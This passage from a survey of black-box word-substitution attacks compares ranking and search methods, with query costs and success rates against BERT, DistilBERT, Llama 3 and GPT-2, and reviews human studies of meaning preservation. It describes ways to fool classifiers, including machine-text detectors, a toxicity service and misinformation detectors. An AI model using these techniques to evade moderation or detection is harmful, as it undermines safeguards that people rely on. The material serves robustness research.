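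*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a good ranking matters mainly when changes are limited. It compares the deletion ranking with BinarySelect, a rougher method that uses fewer queries. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn to see which removal lowers the probability more. It then splits that half in two and repeats the process until one word is left. This takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries for a text of $n$ words. Finding the next word takes fewer queries because BinarySelect stores the earlier results.

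On IMDB, BinarySelect found its first word after 17.2 queries on average, while scoring every word took 230.6. But in 583 of 1,000 reviews, the word that deletion ranked first wasn't among BinarySelect's top ten. BinarySelect follows whichever half of the text matters more as a whole, so it can miss an important word surrounded by unimportant ones.

Ghosh and Rusert combined both methods with WordNet synonyms and ran the attack with and without a limit on the number of changed words. The table shows the results on IMDB for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that was 96.8% accurate before the attack. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

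| Limit on changed words | Deletion ranking | BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 | 37.2%, 305 | 58.2%, 156 |
| None | 3.4%, 407 | 3.8%, 526 |

The better ranking lowered accuracy by a further 21 points with the limit, but the difference nearly disappeared without it. BinarySelect then no longer saved queries either, because an attack that changes many words has to score most single words as well as the larger pieces of text.

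Text length had a similar effect. With the 15-word limit, the deletion ranking was ahead by 15 to 28 points on IMDB, depending on the victim model, but by only about 2 to 4 points on AG's News. Fifteen words are 7% of an average IMDB review but more than a third of an average news item, so the limit seldom constrained attacks on news items much.

This experiment compares a good ranking with a mediocre one, BinarySelect, rather than with a random order. It still supports the explanation of why the 2019 and 2020 results conflict, because the difference between the two rankings was large or almost zero depending only on the limit.

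Ghosh and Rusert also calculated how many queries an attacker could save by knowing in advance how many words had to be changed. Using BinarySelect for reviews that needed up to 30 changes and deletion for the others would have lowered the average from 407 queries to 341, with the same final accuracy of 3.4%. A real attacker doesn't have this information, and choosing the method by the classifier's confidence in the original text didn't reduce the number of queries, which was at least 419.

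Belde and colleagues extended these tests in 2025 to more recent models, including Llama 3, with no limit on the number of changes. Their methods narrow the search to a sentence or a segment, then score each word inside it. On IMDB, every method they tried against Llama 3 succeeded on 97% to 100% of reviews. Ranking by deletion changed the fewest words, 7%, compared with 8% to 11% for the others. As with BERT, the choice of ranking had little effect on success and a larger effect on the number of edits.

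The new methods of Belde and colleagues made modest savings in queries over the usual deletion ranking. Against DistilBERT, they reduced the count from 425 to 362, or about 15%, and against Llama 3 the best of them reduced it from 430 to 415. The paper reports a larger saving, up to 25.82%, but its example, a drop from 484 queries to 362 against DistilBERT, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. The new methods needed at most a quarter as many queries as PWWS and CLARE, but they changed two to four times as large a share of the words.

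Some of Belde and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, the success rates ranged from 69% to 99%, though every method used the same synonyms and could change every word. They don't explain the wide range, and they ran the test only once, on 1,000 reviews, so we can't tell whether it would recur.

Two other papers report gains from ranking in newer settings. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of machine-written text. Choosing words or word pieces at random instead of by importance lowered its success rate by 20.81 points. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack on large language models used as classifiers. The attacker asks the model to state its confidence in its answer and uses the reply in place of a probability. Ranking words by how much deleting each one changes the stated confidence can make this attack more effective,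 although stated confidence is a coarser signal than a real probability.

None of these newer experiments ranks words by gradient. The best evidence comparing gradient ranking with deletion ranking under equal constraints is still the 2020 benchmark, which tested attacks on BERT and an LSTM.

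## What does a single fixed ranking miss, and how have later attacks repaired it?

A fixed ranking scores each word while all the others are still in place, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing several words together. Some later attacks search over combinations or score the words again after each change, which usually takes more queries. Others keep the ranking but produce it with fewer queries.

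### Two words that work better together

In *CRank*, Chen and Liu (2021) took a convolutional network that classifies film-review sentences, masked words in the fragment "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife", and recorded the network's confidence in its original label.

| Words masked | Confidence in the original label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.96 |
| taxes | 0.71 |
| year's | 0.84 |
| ex-wife | 0.88 |
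| taxes and year's | 0.62 |
| taxes and ex-wife | 0.49 |

Leave-one-out ranks "taxes" first, "year's" second and "ex-wife" third. An attack that may change two words follows this order and only lowers the confidence to 0.62, although changing "taxes" and "ex-wife" would have flipped the label. "Year's" and "taxes" belong to the same phrase, so they probably give the network similar evidence. Once "taxes" is masked, the drop in confidence from masking "year's" shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09, while the drop from masking "ex-wife" grows from 0.08 to 0.22.

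Without a limit, the attack would go on to "ex-wife" and probably succeed with three changes instead of two. But in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that changing the top three words can fail even where changing only the first and third works. Suppose replacing a review's top word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70, and replacing the second lowers it to 0.66. TextFooler keeps both changes because each lowered the probability. Replacing the third then gives 0.55. If the second replacement weakens the effect of the third, replacing only the first and third might have given 0.45, but TextFooler never undoes a change.

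### Greedy and beam search

Full greedy search can avoid this problem because it retests every remaining change each round. In the example above, it would mask "taxes" first, then, with "taxes" masked, compare the other words and choose "ex-wife".

Greedy search can still fail, because the best first change may not belong to the best pair. Suppose that changing word A gives 0.70, B gives 0.75 and C gives 0.78, while A and B together give 0.58, A and C give 0.60, and B and C give 0.45. Greedy search starts with A and can no longer reach the pair that works. A beam search of width two keeps both the text with A changed and the text with B changed, extends both in the next round, and finds B and C. A beam of width $b$ takes up to about $b$ times as many queries as greedy search, or on the order of $b \times W^2 \times T$ queries for $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each.

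### Genetic and swarm search

Beam search always builds on the best texts so far. Genetic and swarm searches also make random changes, so a text that does poorly in one round can still contribute to a later success. Yoo and colleagues tested the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, with a population of 60 texts and at most 20 generations. It works as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the text. In each copy, pick a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and replace it with its most damaging substitute.
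2. Score all 60 texts. Stop if the best one flips the label. Otherwise, copy it unchanged into the next generation.
3. Fill the other 59 places with "children". Draw two parents at random for each child, giving better-scoring texts a higher chance, and combine words from both.
4. Replace one more random word in each child with its most damaging substitute, then return to step 2.

If one parent has a change to "taxes" and the other a change to "ex-wife", their child can inherit both. For each child, the attack queries the substitutes of only one word, so the total is of order $g \times p \times T$ queries for $g$ generations, a population of $p$ and $T$ substitutes per word. With ten substitutes per word, that is about 12,000 queries at most, regardless of the text's length.

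Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, also starts with 60 altered texts. In each round, the program generates every possible single-word change to each text and picks one at random. It then mixes the result with the best earlier version of that text and the best version of any text in the swarm. The mixing moves the swarm towards promising combinations, while the random changes keep introducing new ones. Generating changes at every position multiplies the number of queries by the number of words, to about 240,000 at most for a twenty-word review.

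### The price of a wider search

The table shows the results of these searches against BERT in the 2020 benchmark that also compared the word orders. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 78.6%, 214 | 87.3%, 77 |
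| Beam of 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 95.0%, 10,766 | 80.6%, 392 | 89.2%, 97 |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 81.2%, 632 | 89.4%, 125 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.0%, 477 |
| Swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 89.1%, 398 |

On Yelp with HowNet, greedy search gained only 1.3 points over the deletion ranking and used ten times as many queries. On MR with HowNet, it gained 25 points with less than four times as many queries, so on short texts with many substitutes, a fixed ranking can give up too much performance to justify the queries it saves.

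Swarm search had an average success rate 1.2 points higher than beam search with a width of eight, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the same beam search in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

The population-based searches also changed more words. On Yelp reviews that every method could alter, with embedding-based substitutions, greedy search changed 3.41% of the words and the beam of eight changed 3.20%, or about five words in a 152-word review. The genetic algorithm changed about eight words and the swarm about ten. Greedy and beam search add one change per round and stop as soon as the label flips, while the random changes and mixing in population-based searches can introduce replacements that the attack doesn't need.

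Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods at equal query budgets. On Yelp and MR, the ranked attacks led at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. They recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and a ranked attack for texts longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

### When greedy choice is close to the best

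Greedy search is provably near-optimal if the changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Suppose each word has one substitute, and let $f(S)$ be the fall in the correct class's score when the attack replaces the words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$ and every word $w$ outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{w\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{w\}) - f(B)$$

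This means that replacing a word never helps more after other replacements than before them. If extra replacements also never reduce the fall, then greedy search with $k$ replacements achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest fall possible with $k$ replacements.

To see why, let $f^*$ be that largest fall. Adding all $k$ of the best words to the greedy text would bring the fall to at least $f^*$. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of those words add up to at least the remaining gap, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy search picks a change at least as good as that one. After $k$ rounds, the gap is at most

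$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k f^* \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{e} f^*$$

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved that submodularity holds for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions.

Whether the "taxes" example shows diminishing returns depends on the scale. On the probability scale it doesn't, since masking "ex-wife" helps more after "taxes" is masked. Probabilities change slowly near 1, so the first change to a confidently classified text often looks weak. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, remove this effect. On that scale, masking "ex-wife" lowers the score by 1.19 on its own and by 0.94 after "taxes", and masking "year's" lowers it by 1.52 and 0.41, so both words show diminishing returns. With two classes, log-odds and probabilities put texts in the same order, so greedy search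 makes the same choices on either scale.

The example also shows why submodularity doesn't justify a fixed ranking. The value of "year's" falls much further than that of "ex-wife", and an attack can discover this only by measuring the values again.

Changes do not have diminishing returns when either of two words is enough to support the prediction by itself, because changing the second word then helps the attack more than changing the first.

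Even where the guarantee holds, the label may not flip. Suppose the original class has log-odds of 3 and the best three changes would lower them by 4, to −1. The guarantee ensures a fall of only about 2.5, which would leave the original class with a probability of about 0.62. The guarantee also assumes a simple limit on the number of changes, while many attacks require the whole text to stay similar to the original.

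Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular. In their tests, greedy search often came close to methods that need more queries, but not always. On Yelp reviews with WordNet substitutions, greedy search succeeded on 63.2% and swarm search on 74.9%, so greedy search missed an allowed solution for more than a tenth of the reviews.

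### Between a fixed list and a full search

An attack can also score the remaining words again after each change. Chen and Liu compared this with a single ranking on two older networks and three datasets, using character edits. Ranking again raised the average success rate from 66.87% to 78.30% and the average number of queries from 102 to 253. Queries rose only from 23 to 27 for short film-review sentences, but from 233 to 569 for IMDB reviews.

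Yang and colleagues instead choose each word's most damaging substitute once, using the original text, and then search for the best combination of these substitutes. Their program starts with the best single change, tests it with each of the other substitutes, keeps the best pair, and continues in this way. If it reuses its earlier results, three changes to a twenty-word review with ten candidates per word take 238 queries, compared with 571 for full greedy search. However, a substitute chosen for the original text may no longer be the best one after other words change.

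With the same WordNet candidates and a limit of 20 replacements, this search succeeded on 95.58% of IMDB reviews against a convolutional network and changed 4.5 words on average, while PWWS succeeded on 90.56% and changed 5.87. Across seven combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was 0.6 to 5.5 points higher than that of PWWS, and it changed fewer words in every case. The full attack also takes candidates from HowNet and replaces some two-word phrases as a unit, such as "Olympic Games" with "Olympiad". It took 2.87 hours on AG's News, compared with 1.05 hours for PWWS.

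*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* combines a fixed ranking with a beam search. For each word, the attack can try replacements from RoBERTa, delete the word or leave it alone, so the beam can keep a text in which the first and third words have changed but the second hasn't. Once the attack has found enough texts that flip the label, usually ten, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

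This search succeeds often but needs many queries. Against a RoBERTa propaganda detector trained partly on adversarial examples, it succeeded on 97% of texts with about 10,300 queries each, while BERT-Attack succeeded on 32% with 118. Widening the beam brought smaller and smaller gains. A test on 30 texts used an overall score from 0 to 1 that combines success with similarity in meaning and spelling. Going from a beam of 10 to one of 60 raised the score from 0.44 to 0.53 and the number of queries from 531 to 7,152. A beam of 100 scored 0.55 with 16,500 queries.

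The BeamAttack paper also tests whether the explanation method LIME ranks words better than masking them one at a time. In seven pairs of runs with matching beam settings, LIME gave the higher score in three and masking in four. LIME used between 1.7 and 7.5 times as many queries as masking.

- When BERT checked factual claims, LIME scored 0.80 with 5,520 queries and masking scored 0.78 with 733.
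- When BERT detected rumours, LIME scored 0.54 with 16,343 queries and masking scored 0.69 with 5,947.

For one RoBERTa model, the best-performing method changed with the beam width, so LIME is hard to recommend to an attacker who pays for queries.

The high success rates also don't measure how many of the attacks are usable. Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's texts kept their original meaning. Nearly all of that sample came from attacks on the specially trained RoBERTa model, which probably needed the most drastic changes.

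### Rankings that use fewer queries

Like PWWS, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) tests substitutes before ranking the words, but it tests only a sample of the substitutes. The attack first trains a separate attention model on a similar dataset, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. One pass through this model gives every word a weight without querying the victim.

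The attack then puts each substitute for a word into the text and converts the results to vectors with a sentence encoder. It groups similar vectors by locality-sensitive hashing, which draws five random directions and records whether each vector points with or against each of them. Vectors with the same five answers go into the same group. For two vectors at an angle of 10 degrees, the probability of this is

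$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{180}\right)^5 \approx 0.75$$

The attack queries the classifier with one random text from each group, assuming that similar texts affect the classifier similarly. If a word's ten substitutes fall into three groups, the attack needs three queries instead of ten. The word's score is the largest drop in probability multiplied by the attention weight.

The table compares this attack with four others on IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim model. Each comparison uses the other attack's own candidates and constraints, and each cell gives the success rate and average number of queries.

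| Other attack | Its result | Attention and hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 99.0%, 81,351 | 97.4%, 737 |
| Genetic | 66.3%, 7,945 | 71.1%, 379 |
| PWWS | 97.5%, 1,584 | 96.4%, 563 |
| TextFooler | 98.8%, 1,130 | 98.4%, 750 |

Maheshwary and colleagues report 75% fewer queries on average, but much of that reduction comes from the comparisons with the two population-based searches. Compared with TextFooler, the reduction ranged from 12% to 39% across their datasets and models. The method also changed more words than PWWS on IMDB, 7.5% against 5.2%. When they ranked words by attention weights alone, the attack needed 851 queries, compared with 508 for a random order. Neither order uses any queries for ranking, and they don't explain the difference.

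CRank, by Chen and Liu, saves queries by reusing scores. It masks the rest of the text instead of the word being scored. To score "dumb", it sends the classifier three mask tokens, "dumb", and three more mask tokens, and records the confidence in the original label. This score doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so the attacker can reuse it whenever "dumb" appears in another text.

CRank reduced the average number of queries from 102 to 25, while the success rate fell only from 66.87% to 65.91%. Success rates varied widely by dataset, however. CRank succeeded on 62.79% of IMDB reviews, compared with 73.17% for the usual ranking, but it was ahead by about 8 points on AG's News. A loss on some datasets is unsurprising, because a score without context gives "funny" the same importance in "very funny" and "not funny". Chen and Liu tested CRank only with character edits on older networks,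 not with synonyms or on BERT.

An attacker with many texts to alter can also learn from past queries. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, label every earlier query by whether it flipped the prediction and train a logistic regression on the labeled queries. They use its coefficients to rank the words of the next text. The attacker still has to rank words by deletion in the first texts, because there are no past queries yet.

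The attack also reuses information within a text. When a replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, the attack records the shift in embedding space from the original word to the replacement. For the next word, it tests only the 30 of about 100 synonyms whose shifts are closest in direction to the most successful shift so far.

On IMDB, these two methods together reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 404 per review, with BERT's accuracy after the attack almost unchanged at 13.4%. The learned ranking alone reduced them to 430. Other details of the setup probably contributed to that saving of 704 queries, since a deletion ranking uses only about 216 and the attack changed more words with the learned ranking. Li and Yang also reduced a genetic attack's queries from 6,493 to 212. However, they took the original figure from another paper and used a population of about five in their own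 version, so the learned ranking doesn't account for the whole reduction.

### Rankings from a substitute model

Hossam and colleagues take the whole ranking from a model of their own. Their Explain2Attack trains two networks together on texts from a similar domain. A selector network picks $k$ words from each text, and a classifier has to predict the label from those words alone. Training pushes the selector towards the set $S$ of words $X_S$ that reveals the most about the label $Y$:

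$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} I(X_S; Y), \qquad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the selector and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. After training, the attacker discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words in the texts they want to alter. TextFooler's replacement stage then substitutes words in that order.

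Hossam and colleagues report success rates at least as high as those of the best existing attacks, with fewer queries. But ranking takes only about a fifth of TextFooler's queries on IMDB, so eliminating those queries could save no more than that unless the new order also finds useful words sooner.

A substitute model can also choose the edits. Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip. It picks both the character to flip and its replacement, so the attacker can prepare the altered text without querying the victim. On 136 toxic comments, an average of five flips per comment lowered Google Perspective's average toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.67. The attack's success rate was 42%, including comments whose scores fell only into the "uncertain" range between 0.3 and 0.7.

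### When the classifier returns only a label

Deleting a single word seldom changes the label, so hard-label attacks start by replacing words at random until the label flips. This often leaves a heavily altered text, so the attacks then try to restore the original words. A replacement is necessary only if restoring the original word brings back the correct label.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps a table with a weight for each original word and each of its four candidate substitutes. All weights start at 0. The attack repeatedly selects up to five changed words, favouring positions with low total weight, and replaces each with the original or another candidate. It keeps the new text only if the label is still wrong.

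Suppose the attack restores "funny" where it had used "comical". If the label stays wrong, the weight of "funny" rises by 0.5 and that of "comical" falls by 1, so the position's total weight falls by 0.5 and the attack becomes more likely to edit it again. If the correct label returns, the weight of "funny" falls by 0.5 and that of "comical" rises by 1, so the total rises by 0.5 and the attack tends to leave that position alone. TextHacker also keeps a small population of altered texts and combines them, using the weights to choose between their words.

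Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per text and counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words. Against BERT on IMDB, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Two earlier hard-label attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, succeeded on 77.0% and 78.8% of reviews and changed about 5% of the words. Without the weight table, TextHacker still succeeded on 79.6% but changed 6.2% of the words. Learning which words matter therefore mainly reduces the number of changes.

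With the same budget, the genetic and swarm attacks succeeded on 50.9% and 60.3%, even though they could see scores. Those searches need many queries, so the result doesn't mean that labels are more informative than scores. With 500 queries on the much shorter SNLI texts, the swarm was slightly ahead, at 70.7% against 70.3%. Yu and colleagues also attacked Amazon's sentiment service. TextHacker succeeded on 75% of texts there and the other two hard-label attacks on 65%, but they tested only 20 texts, so the difference is two successes.

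Guo and colleagues argue that earlier hard-label attacks repeat the mistake of a fixed ranking, because they settle one position at a time and don't return to it. Their attack, LBA, samples combinations instead. At each step, it picks one of the positions that the random start had changed, proposes a random synonym there, and decides whether the new text $x'$ is worth a query. The decision depends on the acceptance rate

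$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

where $x^*$ is the current text and $g$ depends on how similar the two texts are to the original. The function $\pi$ multiplies an estimate of the text's quality by the importance of the position, which depends on how often that position has appeared among the changes in texts that fooled the classifier. LBA computes all this without querying the victim. The random choices also let it accept some less promising texts, so it can leave a poor combination and return to positions it changed earlier.

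Guo and colleagues gave every attack a much smaller budget than Yu and colleagues did. The table shows the success rate against BERT, followed by the share of words changed.

| Attack | Reply it needs | MR, 50 queries | IMDB, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 13.7%, 11.4% | 40.3%, 3.1% |
| TextHoaxer | label | 90.7%, 21.6% | 87.3%, 14.1% |
| HQA-Attack | label | 90.7%, 25.2% | 87.3%, 17.9% |
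| LBA | label | 90.7%, 14.0% | 87.3%, 4.2% |

The hard-label attacks have identical success rates because they all use the same random start, so it is more useful to compare the share of words they change. Their lead over TextFooler also comes from that start, which can change many words before the first query. TextFooler, by contrast, uses about 20 of its 50 queries on MR to rank the words. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, TextFooler's success rate rose to 75.0%, still below the hard-label attacks' 93.3%.

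With learned importance, 28.8% of the texts that LBA selected as queries on MR fooled BERT, compared with 21.8% without it. Learned importance also reduced the share of words changed from 16.6% to 14.0%. But LBA considers only the positions that the random start changed, so it can't find a better solution that changes a word that the random start left unchanged.

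## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Most altered texts lose some of the original meaning, but the original label is still correct for many of them. The number depends heavily on the source of the replacement words. An attack exposes a mistake by the classifier only if the correct label has stayed the same.

Most papers use an automatic similarity score to check whether altered texts keep their meaning. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) states the underlying assumption that a label still applies if the altered text is very similar to the original. Without this assumption, people would have to relabel every altered text by hand. Roth and colleagues consider the automatic measures "not yet close to human judgement".

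Human checks have usually been small. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three had no human evaluation, and nine used between 2 and 20 people.

### The attackers' own evidence

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on people as well as models, using 100 film-review sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT. Human judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts and rated their grammar, then compared each altered text with its original. Two native English speakers did each task.

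| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Similarity of the two texts (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

TextFooler changed about 96% of BERT's correct predictions on SNLI. If only 85% of those altered texts kept their original label, the real success rate was about 81%, which is still high. Some of the disagreement over labels may not come from the attack, since people also disagree about unaltered texts.

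Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error: words used in the wrong sense, bad grammar, and changes of content that matter only for some tasks. In an example of the third kind, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid with a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't, because the kid could be a boy. The same swap in a film review would not change the sentiment. This may be why fewer altered texts kept their original label on SNLI than on MR.

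### Tuning the thresholds to human judgement

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking people whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They instead showed crowd workers both texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The study used 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten workers judged each text.

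TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 for preserving meaning, and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues think a text should average at least 4, which means "agree". In one failure, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a sentence praising a film. In another, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review, and BERT's new label of "positive" was arguably reasonable.

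They then looked for thresholds that would satisfy human readers. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on ratings of word pairs. With that fixed, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, and found that at 0.98 workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker and reran TextFooler's search against BERT.

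| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original constraints | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, stricter constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, original constraints | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, stricter constraints | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 points. The word threshold caused most of this drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points.

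Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a threshold of 0.9 also blocks good replacements. Berger and colleagues' counts suggest that most words have no neighbour that close. The stricter success rates therefore probably underestimate how often BERT can be fooled by valid substitutions. The remaining successes do include real mistakes. For example, BERT correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it positive when "films" replaced "film".

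### Judging one replacement at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge individual word replacements. They attacked BERT on AG's News and Yelp with four methods and collected 100 pairs of old and new words from each method. Ten workers judged each pair without context. For another 100 replacements per attack, five workers saw the old and new word in an 11-word fragment of the text. Workers rated their agreement that the replacement preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

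| Attack | Average, word pair alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in the text is acceptable. If $v$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, then

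$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

With $v = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance drops to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each is acceptable alone. But acceptable replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, where a text's replacements are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The 4% figure is rough, and the standard behind it is strict because one doubtful word disqualifies a whole review.

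TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of with the source text. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the source, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

The other attacks lost most of their successes on AG's News when each new word needed a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one in the counter-fitted embeddings. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, PWWS's from 65.0% to 16.4%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%.

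### Reading the altered text without the original

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, using IMDB, Yelp and film-review sentences. Each participant first labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. Later they saw four other altered texts next to their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept the original's meaning.

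Participants gave the correct sentiment for 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the originals. The table shows eight of the attacks, grouped by where they get their replacements. The ninth, by Kuleshov and colleagues, scored 86.8% for sentiment and 2.09 for meaning.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct sentiment | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 2.58 |
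| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA (genetic) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Participants identified the original sentiment of texts altered by BAE and CLARE at little better than chance. They found the fewest new grammar errors in CLARE's texts, so an altered text can be grammatical and still lose its original sentiment.

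The 28% of altered texts that participants labelled "wrongly" isn't the same as the share whose correct label changed, because participants also got 11% of the originals wrong. As a rough correction, suppose that a share $v$ of the altered texts kept their sentiment and the rest reversed it, and that readers were equally reliable on both:

$$0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1-v) = 0.719$$

This gives $v \approx 0.78$. If the damaged texts became ambiguous instead, so that readers had to guess, $v$ would be only about 0.56. For TextFooler, the same two calculations give 0.96 and 0.93, so nearly all of its texts probably kept their label.

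Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly from lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed. A real attack may produce more lightly altered texts, so this sampling could have made the attacks look worse than they are. However, the researchers found no link between the share of changed words and whether readers chose the correct sentiment. Heavier changes did make texts less clear and further from the original meaning.

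Participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Morris and colleagues had found nearly the same overall rates with TextFooler's film-review sentences, at 57.0% for altered sentences and 18.6% for originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants were less suspicious of altered texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and the researchers may have read the answers the wrong way round. If so, grammar errors made readers more suspicious, as one would expect.

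### Why the studies disagree about TextFooler

All four studies tested TextFooler, and their verdicts range from nearly harmless to almost always invalid. The differences in method explain much of this.

| Study | What raters saw | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Altered text alone | Sentiment | 92% same as original |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered text alone | Sentiment | 85.9% correct |
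| Jin and colleagues | Both texts | Similarity | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Both texts, changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserve meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both texts | Whether the altered text preserves meaning | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Two short fragments, change highlighted | Whether the change preserves meaning | 3.47 out of 7 |

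Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the scores in the last four rows are 91, 57, 49 and 41, falling as the question becomes more specific. Hauser and colleagues suspect that raters comparing two long texts ignore the details, so they showed raters only the words around the change.

PWWS did almost as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the two words, but much worse when they saw the fragments, because the WordNet synonyms it substitutes often have the wrong sense for the sentence.

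Someone who sees only the altered text can judge its sentiment but not whether its meaning has changed. If an attack changes "a moving drama" to "a gripping drama", a reader without the original will correctly call it praise, while a reader with both versions may correctly say that the meaning has changed. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) therefore had 60 volunteers judge meaning and sentiment in separate tasks.

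### How importance ranking adds to the problem

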